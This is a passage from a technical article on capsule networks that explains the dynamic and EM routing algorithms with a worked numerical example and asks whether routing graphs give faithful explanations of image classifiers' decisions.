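# Capsule networks: whether the part-whole graphs formed by routing faithfully explain what the model does

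## What capsule networks promise and what a faithful explanation requires

A capsule network is a neural network used mostly to recognise objects in images. Its basic unit, the capsule, is a small group of neurons whose joint output (a vector or matrix) describes one object or part of an object. Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators developed the idea over almost two decades and published the first complete working version in 2017. For each image, a procedure called routing computes how strongly each part belongs to each possible whole. These links form a graph that seems to show which parts the network found and which object it assembled from them. The graph is a large part of why people call capsule networks more interpretable than other neural networks, and researchers have spent several years testing whether the network's decisions really depend on it.

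### What pooling throws away

A face has two eyes, a nose below them and a mouth below the nose. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images when capsules were introduced, finds such parts with learned feature detectors. It applies the same detector at every position in the image, so a detector that learned to respond to eyes in one corner works just as well in the others. At each position the detector outputs a single number, the strength of its response. Many of these networks then pool the numbers. In max-pooling, the network keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so it retains the information that there is an eye in that area but loses the eye's exact position within it.

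Losing a little positional information is useful, since a face that moves by one pixel is still a face. But the loss adds up over successive layers, and Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) argued in *Transforming Auto-encoders* that it eventually makes precise spatial relationships impossible to compute. If the upper layers no longer represent the distance between nose and mouth, they cannot distinguish one person's face from another's. In the extreme, they may respond to a scrambled face much as they do to a real one.

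*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) added an argument about efficiency. A convolutional network handles shifts automatically, but not rotation, scaling or shear. To handle those, its designers must either copy each detector for every combination of them or enlarge the training set to match. Covering ten orientations, ten sizes and ten degrees of shear would take a thousand copies of each detector. A unit that outputs orientation and size as numbers does not have to be copied for each combination of the two.

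Hinton and his co-authors wanted such a unit in 2011, and they called it a capsule. A capsule outputs the probability that its object or part is present, together with its instantiation parameters, also called its pose, which are properties such as position, size, rotation or thickness. Suppose the face slides three pixels to the right. The probability of a face should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the input is transformed. The horizontal position in the pose should be equivariant, meaning that it changes predictably to match the transformation, in this case by rising by three. Hinton and colleagues showed that a network can learn this, using thirty capsules and images of handwritten digits. When they moved a digit by three pixels, a capsule's position output moved with it, except near the edge of the range that the capsule could represent. They had made the task easier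 by giving the network the size of each shift as an extra input.

Pose also helps test whether parts form a whole. A capsule network can use the pose of a mouth to predict the face's position, size and tilt, and can do the same with the pose of a nose. If these predictions, which capsule researchers call votes, agree, the nose and mouth are in the right relation to form a face. If the mouth is above the nose, the votes disagree. The knowledge used to make a vote (roughly, where mouths sit in faces) is stored in learned weights and holds from every viewpoint, while the pose of a particular mouth is represented in the neurons' activity and changes with the image. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged a limitation of this scheme, which is that a capsule can describe only one instance of its part at a time and so cannot properly represent two mouths in the same small region.

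### From parsing images to a working network

Attempts to parse images predate capsules. In 1999 Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh, in *Learning to Parse Images*, borrowed the parse tree from linguistics, where it shows how words group into phrases and phrases into a sentence, and built a probabilistic model that infers such a tree for each image. On 120 images of pairs of overlapping handwritten digits, the model had an error rate of 21.7%, compared with 19.2% for one of the authors. The 2011 paper introduced capsules only at the lowest level, so its network learned parts with poses but did not assemble them into wholes. In 2017 Sabour and colleagues added a routing procedure that uses agreement among votes to decide which parts go with which whole. Their network misclassified 0.25% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network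 with more than four times as many parameters.

Many studies followed, but their accuracy results were disappointing. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network reached 60% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the best convolutional networks and transformers reached 90%. The case for capsules therefore rests largely on interpretability. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (Renzulli, 2024) lists it among their expected benefits, along with robustness and awareness of pose. *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023) cites applications in healthcare, autonomous driving and finance, where people have good reason to want an explanation.

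### Parse trees and routing graphs

In the parse tree of an image, every part that is present has exactly one parent, the whole it belongs to. Eyes, nose and mouth belong to a face, and the face and hair might belong to a head. Allowing only one parent makes sense for opaque objects, since a visible nose belongs to only one face. Sabour and colleagues compare the tree to a sculpture carved from a rock. The trained network already contains every capsule and every possible link, and for a given image the active capsules become nodes and each gets one parent in the layer above.

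Routing gives each link from a lower capsule to a higher one a coupling coefficient, a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights leaving one lower capsule sum to 1. The routing graph for an image has capsules as nodes and these coefficients as link weights. Mitterreiter and colleagues call the links fuzzy edges and interpret each weight as the probability that the two capsules connect. A parse tree is the ideal case, in which all of each part's weight goes to the one whole it belongs to. An eye capsule with 0.95 of its weight on the face comes close. If its weight is spread evenly over ten wholes, the graph gives no information about where the eye belongs.

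Real routing graphs are larger and flatter than the face example suggests. The 2017 network computes 1,152 primary capsules from ordinary convolutional features and links each one to ten class capsules, one for each digit. Each image therefore has 11,520 links but only a single level of parts and wholes. The network was trained to identify the digit in each image and to reconstruct the image from the correct digit's capsule. The training labels identified the digits but not their parts, so if the primary capsules do stand for strokes, loops or corners, the network learned this without part labels.

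### Faithful and plausible explanations

Routing graphs are appealing partly because the network produces them while computing its answer, so nobody needs a separate tool to reconstruct what happened. This is an advantage, but it doesn't establish whether the graph explains anything. Researchers who study language models had already encountered the same problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. To be faithful, a routing graph must show what the output depends on. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words supposedly behind each decision of a text model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks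 when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the decisions that come with sensible-looking highlights. The highlights are useful and often convincing, but they don't reflect how the model decided.

Nobody can therefore establish that an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. So if a routing graph has strong links from the loop of a 9 and weak links from the background, that is evidence only that the graph is plausible.

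Jacovi and Goldberg also make no exception for models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Their cautionary example is attention, which language models use to compute how much weight to give each word. Some researchers treated those weights as explanations, but others then questioned whether they were faithful. The example applies closely to capsule networks because Sabour and colleagues themselves suggest viewing routing as a kind of attention.

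Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation simplifies the model and will misdescribe it on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That approach seems right for capsule networks too. Graphs that mislead on most images, across many networks, are much stronger evidence against faithfulness than a misleading graph for one image, which proves little.

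### Four conditions for a routing graph

For a routing graph to explain a decision in the way its supporters hope, four things have to be true.

1. Its nodes stand for parts.
2. Its links depend on the image.
3. The output depends on its links.
4. It changes in the right way when the image shifts, turns or changes size.

According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the 2017 design assumes that active capsules represent visual entities regardless of viewpoint and that coupling coefficients represent the part-whole relationships in the particular image. The definition of faithfulness adds the requirement that the model's output depend on these part-whole links.

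A link of weight 0.9 between primary capsule 407 and the class capsule for the digit 9 is informative only if capsule 407 responds to something a person can recognise, such as a closed loop. If it responds to loops in some images and thick strokes in others, the graph may describe the model's arithmetic correctly without showing how parts form a whole.

Hinton and colleagues had already made the case for links that vary with the image in 1999. They objected to an earlier family of models that used a fixed tree, because a tree that is identical for every image cannot be a parse tree. A fixed graph could still accurately describe the network in general, as a wiring diagram does, but it could not explain why the network classified one image as a 4 and another as a 9.

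To find out whether the output depends on the links, researchers have to intervene, for example by cutting the strong links or setting all the weights equal, and see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the general method as erasure. Removing what an explanation marks as important should change the decision, while removing what it marks as unimportant should not. If a network gives the same answers with all its coupling coefficients equal, the differences between links in its routing graph explain nothing about those answers. Erasure assumes that the pieces contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. It may not hold for capsules, because routing gives more weight to votes that agree with one another, so removing one vote can change the weight of the rest.

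The list simplifies what should happen when the viewpoint changes. If a photograph of a face is rotated by twenty degrees, the links in its parse tree should be invariant, with the same parts under the same whole, while the poses inside the capsules should be equivariant, rotating by twenty degrees too. Shifts are more complicated because each primary capsule in the 2017 network covers a fixed region of the image, so which capsule is active roughly encodes where the part is. If a digit moves far enough, the same loop activates a different capsule of the same type. The pattern of links should then move across the grid with the digit, and a test that compared the links one by one would wrongly penalise the network for this.

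A network can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If its output depends on the links but nobody can tell what the nodes represent, the graph is faithful but unreadable. It is more dangerous when the nodes are easy to name but the links don't affect the output, because the graph will look like a correct explanation.

### The images behind the evidence

Most tests of these conditions date from 2017 to 2024 and use small images. Five sets recur.

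- MNIST: 70,000 grey handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- The University of Toronto's *affNIST*: MNIST digits after rotation, shearing, scaling and shifting, on a canvas of 40 by 40 pixels, prepared with capsule research in mind.
- SVHN: about 99,000 colour photographs of house numbers, often with pieces of neighbouring digits in the frame.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and cats.
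- CelebA: about 202,000 photographs of faces, with the classes male and female in the capsule studies; a subset has annotations of facial parts.

The choice of images limits what a test can show. Digits have no agreed parts, so a researcher must judge by eye whether a capsule has found one. The annotated faces in CelebA provide an independent record of where the parts are. Backgrounds also matter. On CIFAR-10, Sabour and colleagues reached an error rate of 10.6% by combining seven networks, about the same as convolutional networks achieved when they were first tried on that dataset. They think this is partly because capsules do better when they can account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 are too varied for that. A clean graph on MNIST, where the background is plain black, is therefore weak evidence about photographs.

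### Interpretation and explanation

In the most recent survey of the field, *A taxonomy of interpretation and explanation methods for capsule network architectures* (*Neurocomputing*, 2026), Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo sort existing methods into four categories and distinguish two tasks. Model interpretation examines the inner workings of a trained network, such as what its capsules have learned to respond to, while model explanation justifies the network's predictions, such as why it classified an image as a 9. They find that interpretation of capsule networks has received more attention and that explanation remains relatively unexplored.

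For ordinary convolutional networks, *FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) describes the opposite pattern, with explanation extensively studied and interpretation neglected. This difference is surprising because capsule networks compute a new graph for each image, which seems well suited to explaining single predictions. However, there may be little work of either kind on capsule networks. Tawalbeh and Oramas's earlier study described efforts to interpret them as almost non-existent.

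Other authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two terms interchangeably. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (2019) calls a model "explainable" if it gives reasons at a human level, as a person might justify the answer "cat" by pointing to whiskers, paws and fur. It calls a model "interpretable" if an outsider can draw some conclusions about its internals. Under these definitions, a model could be explainable without being faithful if its prediction did not rely on the attributes it listed.

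Under the 2026 taxonomy, interpretation asks what a capsule stands for, while explanation asks whether the model's answer for one image depended on that capsule's links. Both questions need answers for a routing graph. Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo still present capsule networks as a promising route to models that are interpretable by design, because the networks explicitly model part-whole hierarchies. Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for those hierarchies in networks of the 2017 design and found no sign of a parse tree emerging.

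## How routing computes the links between parts and wholes

The network computes the weights in a routing graph anew for every image, using a short calculation. The meaning of a weight of 0.8 depends on the details of that calculation, which are easiest to see by following one digit through the network that Sabour and colleagues built in 2017.

### From pixels to votes

The input is an MNIST digit, 28 by 28 pixels. An ordinary convolutional layer slides 256 learned detectors, each 9 by 9 pixels, over the image one pixel at a time, producing a 20 by 20 grid with 256 numbers at every position. A second convolution, also with 9 by 9 windows but moving two steps at a time, reduces this to a 6 by 6 grid. The network groups the outputs at each of the 36 positions into 32 primary capsules of eight numbers each, for a total of 1,152 capsules. Each of the 32 capsule types uses the same convolutional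 weights at every position.

Two stacked 9 by 9 windows cover 17 by 17 pixels of the image. The digit fits in a 20 by 20 box, so a primary capsule near the middle can receive input from nearly three quarters of that box. These capsules might therefore represent more of the digit than the word "part" suggests, since nothing in the design confines one of them to a single stroke.

Next come the votes. For every pair of a primary capsule i and a class capsule j, the network has a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ, which turns the eight numbers of the primary capsule's output uᵢ into a vote of sixteen numbers:

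ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The network has 11,520 of these matrices, each with 128 weights. Together they hold about 1.5 million of the network's 6.8 million weights, not counting the part that reconstructs the image. Nearly all the rest are in the second convolution. Routing adds no learned weights here. Its starting values could be learned, but Sabour and colleagues found that equal starting values were enough for MNIST.

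### Dynamic routing

Each of the ten class capsules now has 1,152 votes for what its output should be. Dynamic routing computes how much each vote should count by repeating four steps.

1. Coupling coefficients: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)
2. Weighted sum: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ
3. Squashing: vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖)
4. Agreement update: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

The b's are running scores, one for each link, all starting at zero. Step 1 applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive coefficients that sum to 1. With ten equal scores, every coefficient starts at 0.1. Step 2 multiplies each vote by its coefficient and adds up the results for each class capsule.

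The squashing function in step 3 changes the length of the sum but not its direction. A length of 3 becomes 0.9, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. The output is always shorter than 1, so Sabour and colleagues can treat its length as the probability that the digit is present. Because the function shrinks short vectors so much, it causes trouble in deeper networks. Mitterreiter and colleagues replaced it with one that is more sensitive near zero so that they could stack several capsule layers.

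Step 4 measures agreement by taking the scalar product of a vote and the class capsule's output. The product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The network adds the product to the link's score and returns to step 1. Sabour and colleagues run the loop three times, and the network then predicts the class whose capsule has the longest output.

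Training adjusts the convolutions and the vote matrices to reduce two losses. The margin loss for class k is

Lₖ = Tₖ · max(0, 0.9 − ‖vₖ‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − Tₖ) · max(0, ‖vₖ‖ − 0.1)²

where Tₖ is 1 if the digit k is in the image and 0 if it is not. Suppose the image shows a 9, the capsule for 9 has length 0.7 and the capsule for 4 has length 0.3, while all the others are shorter than 0.1. The penalty is 0.2² for the first and half of 0.2² for the second, or 0.06 in total. Because each class has its own loss, the network can also learn to report two different digits in one image.

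The other loss comes from a small reconstruction network of three fully connected layers. During training, it receives the sixteen numbers of the correct class capsule, with the other class capsules set to zero, and produces a reconstruction of the image from them. The loss is the summed squared difference between the reconstructed pixels and the real ones. Sabour and colleagues multiply it by 0.0005 so that it does not dominate the margin loss.

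Training uses a margin loss, which rewards class capsules for having the right lengths, and a reconstruction loss, which rewards them for carrying enough detail to redraw the digit. Neither loss contains the coupling coefficients, so training never rewards the network for linking a loop to the right digit or for giving each part a single parent. Any pattern of links that produces suitable class capsules is acceptable.

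### An example with three parts and two wholes

In a small example, three lower capsules vote for two higher ones, A and B, and each vote has two numbers instead of sixteen. The lower capsules agree completely on A, each voting (1, 0), but not at all on B, where their votes are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1).

All scores start at zero, so every coefficient is 0.5. The weighted sum for A is (1.5, 0), which squashing shortens to an output of length 0.69. For B, the votes of capsules 1 and 2 cancel, leaving (0, 0.5), which squashing shortens to length 0.20. Each vote for A has an agreement of 0.69 with A's output, while the votes for B have agreements of 0, 0 and 0.20 with B's output. These agreements are added to the scores, the softmax gives new coefficients towards A of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.62, and the loop starts again.

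| Iteration | Capsule 1 to A | Capsule 2 to A | Capsule 3 to A | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

As its designers intended, the procedure finds the whole that the parts agree on and moves their weight towards it. But capsule 3 has a weaker link to A than capsules 1 and 2 do, even though all three cast the same vote for A. The difference comes entirely from B. The votes of capsules 1 and 2 for B cancelled, so B's output pointed the way capsule 3 had voted, and this gave capsule 3 a small agreement with B. A coupling coefficient depends on how well a part fits one whole compared with the others available, so a weak link to A can mean a poor fit with A or a tolerable fit with another whole.

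### Weight from silent parts

The softmax runs over the higher capsules, so the weights leaving each lower capsule sum to 1 whatever that capsule's output is. If the example had a fourth capsule whose votes pointed the same way as capsule 1's but were a hundredth as long, their short length would mean that the capsule had detected almost nothing. Its agreements would be tiny, its scores would hardly move from zero, and in the third iteration its coefficients would still be about 0.504 for A and 0.496 for B. In a network with ten classes, such a capsule would keep a coefficient of roughly 0.1 for each class.

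The coefficients of a nearly inactive capsule add up to the same total as those of the most active one. This does little harm to the classification, because each higher capsule sums the products of coefficient and vote, cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ, and a nearly inactive capsule's votes are usually very short. It is more serious for the graph. If somebody draws the links from the coefficients alone, both capsules get the same total line thickness. Weighting the links by the lower capsule's activity corrects this only roughly, since a large vote matrix can turn a short output into a long vote.

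An active capsule can also have no proper parent. A patch of sky in a photograph of a bird belongs to none of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, but a softmax over those classes still divides all of the capsule's weight among them. For that dataset, Sabour and colleagues added a "none-of-the-above" option to the softmax and report that it helped. The MNIST network has no such option, so every capsule that responds to a stray mark contributes a full unit of weight to the digits.

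### The number of iterations

In the table, capsule 1 has a routing weight of 0.50, 0.67, 0.82 or more than 0.99 on A, depending only on how many iterations the network's designer chooses. The image and the learned weights are the same in every row. With one iteration, the coefficients keep their starting values, so routing is uniform. Whether this reduces accuracy is a separate question that needs its own experiments. With ten iterations, the graph looks like a perfect parse tree.

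Sabour and colleagues chose three routing iterations after measuring how much the scores changed in each one. Late in training on MNIST, the average change was 0.007 in the second iteration and 0.00001 in the fifth, and they noticed that more iterations tended to make the network overfit. A change of 0.007 in a score changes a coefficient of 0.1 by less than 0.001, so a typical link in that network apparently barely changed in the second iteration, though some links may have changed much more. The figure for the fifth iteration is harder to understand, because the change in a score is the agreement, which stays large as long as the vote and an active capsule's output point the same way. Perhaps positive and negative changes cancelled in the average.

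Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, found much sharper links. They tested five routing procedures, including dynamic routing, on features from a 34-layer convolutional network, and plotted the distribution of link strengths for four of them. After ten iterations, most links had fallen to zero and a few had risen to 1, which they call polarisation. In dynamic routing, this comes from a feedback loop that nothing in the procedure slows down. A link that is slightly stronger than the others pulls the higher capsule's output towards its vote, which increases the agreement between the two and strengthens the link further.

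They also worked out that once the loop stops changing the weights, each lower capsule either has all its weight on one parent or agrees exactly equally with every parent that still has some of its weight. An exact tie is very unlikely, and they always observed all the weight going to one parent.

One likely reason for the contrast with the 2017 measurements is the number of lower capsules. An output of length 0.9 needs a weighted sum of length 3, and when 1,152 votes contribute to that sum, each can be short. Paik and colleagues averaged the features over the whole image before applying dynamic routing, which leaves far fewer capsules, so each vote has to be longer and the scores rise faster. If this is right, the sharpness of a routing graph depends on the size of the layer and the number of iterations, neither of which is related to the parts in the image.

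Polarising the links rarely changed the answer. Paik and colleagues trained a network with dynamic routing on MNIST for a few epochs (passes through the training images) and compared two ways of reading a class from it. One took the class with the largest activation before routing in the last layer, and the other took the class that had collected the most link weight. Both were right on 95.75% of images and both were wrong on 2.50%. Only one was right on the remaining 1.75%, so the two readings disagreed on at most 4.25% of images. Similarly, in the small example, A is already more than three times as long as B in the first iteration, and later iterations widen the gap.

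### What dynamic routing optimises

For several years it was unclear whether the loop was optimising anything. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, thought that the squashing function of their earlier network ruled out any sensible objective. Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, found one. They show that dynamic routing minimises

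E = −Σⱼ (‖sⱼ‖ − arctan ‖sⱼ‖)

where the coefficients must be non-negative and those leaving each lower capsule must sum to 1.

If z is the length of a higher capsule's weighted sum, the derivative of z − arctan z is z² / (1 + z²), which is the length that the squashing function gives to the output. The agreement ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ therefore measures how fast the objective improves as the coefficient cᵢⱼ increases. Adding the agreement to the score is a step of gradient descent, and the softmax then turns the scores back into weights that satisfy the constraints. Ye and colleagues prove that every iteration lowers E by at least the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. Since E cannot fall forever, those changes must shrink to zero.

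In the example, −E rises from 0.55 in the first iteration to 0.87 in the second and 1.22 in the third. It approaches 1.75, its value when all three lower capsules assign their whole weight to A.

Ye and colleagues also show that E is a concave function of the coefficients, meaning that it curves downwards like an upturned bowl. A concave function over a region with flat sides and sharp corners takes its lowest value at a corner, and the corners of this region are the graphs in which each lower capsule gives all its weight to one parent. The procedure is therefore built to produce polarisation, which explains the feedback loop that Paik and colleagues described. An intermediate value, such as the 0.82 in the example, shows how far the coefficient had moved towards 1 when the routing was stopped, and isn't an estimate of the probability that the part belongs to A.

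The objective favours coefficients that make the higher capsules' weighted sums long, and does not refer to parts and wholes. When the votes are good, maximizing this length amounts to finding agreement, but dynamic routing also pushes the coefficients towards 0 and 1 when the votes are poor.

Ye and colleagues report modest experiments in their 2025 paper. With randomly generated votes, the objective settled, and several higher capsules shrank to zero when routing ran for more than five iterations. In another run, with two-dimensional votes and 20 iterations, one higher capsule shrank to zero while the other three ended with lengths close to 1. They did not train or test a classifier. Their abstract states that routing mostly polarises the links without changing the classification, but the evidence for this comes from 2019 work by Paik and colleagues. The new contribution is the mathematical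 analysis of dynamic routing and closely related methods.

### EM routing

Hinton and colleagues' 2018 procedure replaces both the capsule and the routing loop. They criticized the earlier design for using the length of a vector as a probability, which required the squashing function. They also objected that it measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which hardly distinguishes a good match from an excellent one (the cosine is 0.985 at 10 degrees and 0.996 at 5 degrees). Their third objection was that it used too many weights, since turning one vector of 16 numbers into another takes a matrix of 256.

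In the new design, a capsule has two separate outputs. Its 4 by 4 pose matrix M is meant to describe how the part is positioned relative to the viewer. Its activation a, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the part is present. A vote is the product of the pose matrix and a learned 4 by 4 matrix, so each link needs only 16 weights. Routing then treats the votes as points in 16-dimensional space and looks for tight clusters. Each higher capsule is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cluster with a centre and a spread in every dimension. Routing fits these clusters with a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for doing so.

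1. Every lower capsule i casts a vote Vᵢⱼ = Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ for the pose of every higher capsule j that it can reach.
2. The assignments Rᵢⱼ, which are the coupling coefficients of this procedure, start out equal.
3. In the M-step, the network multiplies each Rᵢⱼ by the lower capsule's activation aᵢ. With the results as weights, it computes the mean and variance of the votes for each higher capsule. The mean becomes that capsule's pose.
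4. Each higher capsule gets an activation aⱼ, which is high if many active parts have voted for it and their votes lie close together.
5. In the E-step, the network computes pⱼ, the density of cluster j at the point where part i voted, and sets Rᵢⱼ = aⱼ pⱼ / Σₖ aₖ pₖ. It then returns to step 3, usually for three iterations in all.

Step 4 compares the lengths of two descriptions of the assigned parts' poses. The network can describe each pose separately, which adds a fixed length per part, or it can switch on the higher capsule, which adds a fixed length once, and then describe only how far each vote lies from the centre of the cluster. The second description is shorter when the votes are close together. The activation is a logistic function of the difference in length multiplied by a number called the inverse temperature. If the difference is 0.5, an inverse temperature of 1 gives an activation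 of 0.62 and an inverse temperature of 10 gives 0.99. Hinton and colleagues raise the inverse temperature at every iteration on a fixed schedule. In *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas compare this to the balance between exploring and exploiting in other algorithms, because later iterations concentrate on the higher capsules that already look promising. The designer's choice of schedule therefore also affects how decisive the graph looks.

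In theory, the coefficients of EM routing mean more than those of dynamic routing, because Rᵢⱼ is the probability that the vote of part i came from cluster j, given the clusters found so far. Silent parts also cause less trouble, because the M-step multiplies their weights by their activation. But the links in a graph could be drawn from the weights before or after this multiplication. After the E-step, the weights leaving each lower capsule sum to 1, as in dynamic routing, even if the capsule is silent. After the multiplication in the M-step, they sum to the capsule's activation. A graph drawn from the E-step weights therefore includes parts that the network did not find, which the M-step weights would leave out.

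The coefficient also depends on the higher capsule's activation. If a vote fits clusters A and B equally well, but A has an activation of 0.9 and B of 0.1, then 0.9 of the part's weight goes to A. This is sensible, since a part should not belong to a whole that is absent. It also means that a strong link to A partly reflects the high activation A already had.

Hinton and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with reading routing coefficients as probabilities. The votes for each higher capsule are computed with different learned matrices, so the spread of one cluster is not comparable with the spread of another. If the matrices for capsule A halved every number in their votes, the votes would lie twice as close together in all 16 dimensions. Their density would rise by a factor of 2¹⁶, about 65,000, although the parts would fit A no better than before. A fair comparison would use the pose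 of each whole to predict the pose of each part, then measure the error in those predictions. Hinton and colleagues describe that method but reject it because it needs too much computation. They argue that comparing the votes instead does no harm because training adjusts the matrices to classify correctly. That is a reasonable defence of the classifier, but a coefficient of 0.9 still doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the part belongs to the whole.

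Polarisation also occurs here. If one vote dominates a cluster, the centre moves onto that vote, the spread shrinks towards zero and the density grows without limit. Statisticians know this failure from ordinary cluster fitting, but Paik and colleagues think it is worse in capsule networks because a typical layer has only nine times as many votes as clusters. *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"* (2019) lists higher capsules with only one lower capsule among three pitfalls for programmers. The other two concern how to normalise the amount of data assigned to each higher capsule and how higher capsules at different positions compete for the same lower one. Hinton and colleagues published no code for EM routing, so other groups had to settle such details themselves, and their implementations could produce different graphs from the same votes. Bondarenko and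 colleagues, who ran two iterations, had difficulty matching the original performance.

The number of routing iterations strongly affects the error rate. Hinton and colleagues tested this on smallNORB, a set of grey stereo photographs of toys taken from many angles. The error rate was 9.7% with one iteration, 2.2% with two, 1.8% with three and 3.9% with five. In that network, at least, refining the links reduced errors, but too many iterations undid some of the improvement.

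### Routing and attention

Attention, the core of the transformer networks behind current language models, resembles routing closely enough that findings about one can seem to apply directly to the other. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Capsules*, set the two side by side. In both, the output is a weighted sum of vectors computed from the inputs, and the weights come from a softmax over scalar products. For a lower unit i and a higher unit j, the weights are

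- routing: exp(ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ûᵢₖ · vₖ), with the sum over the higher units k
- attention: exp(kᵢ · qⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(kₘ · qⱼ / √d), with the sum over the lower units m

The routing formula describes a single update that starts from equal weights. In attention, q is a query computed for the output position, k is a key computed for each input, and d is the number of dimensions in each of these vectors. In routing, a higher capsule's output acts as the query, and a vote is both the key and the content that the network adds up. Attention applies the same few learned matrices to all inputs, while routing in its basic form has a separate matrix for every pair of capsules.

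The important difference between routing and attention is that routing normalizes each input's weights across the outputs, while attention normalizes each output's weights across the inputs. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe these as a "single parent" assumption in routing and a "single child" assumption in attention. Hinton and colleagues had already called their routing procedure attention in the opposite direction.

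In the example with A and B, the agreements with A after the first iteration were 0.69 for all three parts, and those with B were 0, 0 and 0.20. Routing turns these into weights towards A of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.62. Attention would normalise over the parts, giving each a weight of one third towards A, because their votes for A are identical. It would also give B a full unit of incoming weight, the same as A, even though the parts' votes for B differ. Routing allows the totals to differ, and by the third iteration A receives 2.39 units and B only 0.61.

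Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*, built a procedure around this comparison. They keep the softmax over higher capsules, but each iteration uses only the current agreement and does not add it to the earlier ones. They also replace squashing with a standard normalisation step and, after a first pass, update all the capsule layers at once. Dropping the running total changes the links a lot. If that is the only change made to the example, and squashing stays, the weights towards A settle at about 0.69, 0.69 and 0.67 however many iterations are run. Longer vote vectors could still push the weights close to 1, but more iterations alone would not. On CIFAR-10, they found that dynamic routing lost a little accuracy as iterations increased, that EM routing did best with two iterations and much worse with any other number, and that their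 own procedure tended to improve with more.

The direction of normalisation also affects what a graph can be used to explain. The softmax divides each part's routing weight among the possible wholes, so the weights leaving a part have a fixed total, but the weights arriving at a whole do not. With 1,152 primary capsules and ten classes, the average class capsule receives about 115 units of weight, and an individual one could receive anything from almost none to almost all of the 1,152. Explaining why the network classified an image as a 9 involves the weights arriving at the capsule for 9. Ranking the parts by these coefficients compares numbers that the softmax normalised separately for each part. To find out how much each part contributed, one has to multiply its coefficient by its vote and measure how far the result extends in the direction of the capsule's output.

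## How a graph or heatmap is read from the coefficients

A capsule network computes thousands of coefficients for each image, too many for a person to read one by one. Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, argued that routing already separates the relevant coefficients from the rest. Explanation methods for ordinary networks usually run after the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for instance, starts at the output and works back through the layers to the pixels, dividing the credit for the prediction among the neurons in each layer. Shahroudnejad and colleagues think a capsule network builds such a path through the layers during the forward pass, so recovering it requires no backward pass. They call it the "relevance path by agreement".

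### Relevance path by agreement

The argument relies on two properties of the 2017 design. A capsule's length indicates whether its feature is present, and squashing shrinks short vectors towards zero. According to Shahroudnejad and colleagues, unrelated capsules therefore shrink with each iteration and the coefficients on their links approach zero, while the coefficients of the responsible capsules grow. They treat the remaining links as the explanation.

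One example is a network with five capsules for parts of a face. All five output a high probability, yet the face capsule outputs a low one, because the parts are present but their poses don't fit together. This is a good explanation, and more specific than most heatmaps. But it comes from the lengths and the votes, and the coefficients might not show it. If the mouth is above the nose and no other whole suits the mouth better, the mouth can still have a strong link to the face.

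The step about squashing is the weakest part of the argument. Routing squashes the higher capsules, while the outputs of the lower ones stay fixed throughout. A higher capsule that attracts little agreement does shrink, but a lower capsule with near-zero output still divides a total weight of 1 almost evenly among the classes, so its links do not approach zero. Shahroudnejad and colleagues also reverse the normalisation, making the coefficients that arrive at each class capsule sum to 1. If routing worked that way, the parts would compete for a fixed total weight at each class, and ranking them by coefficient would make more sense.

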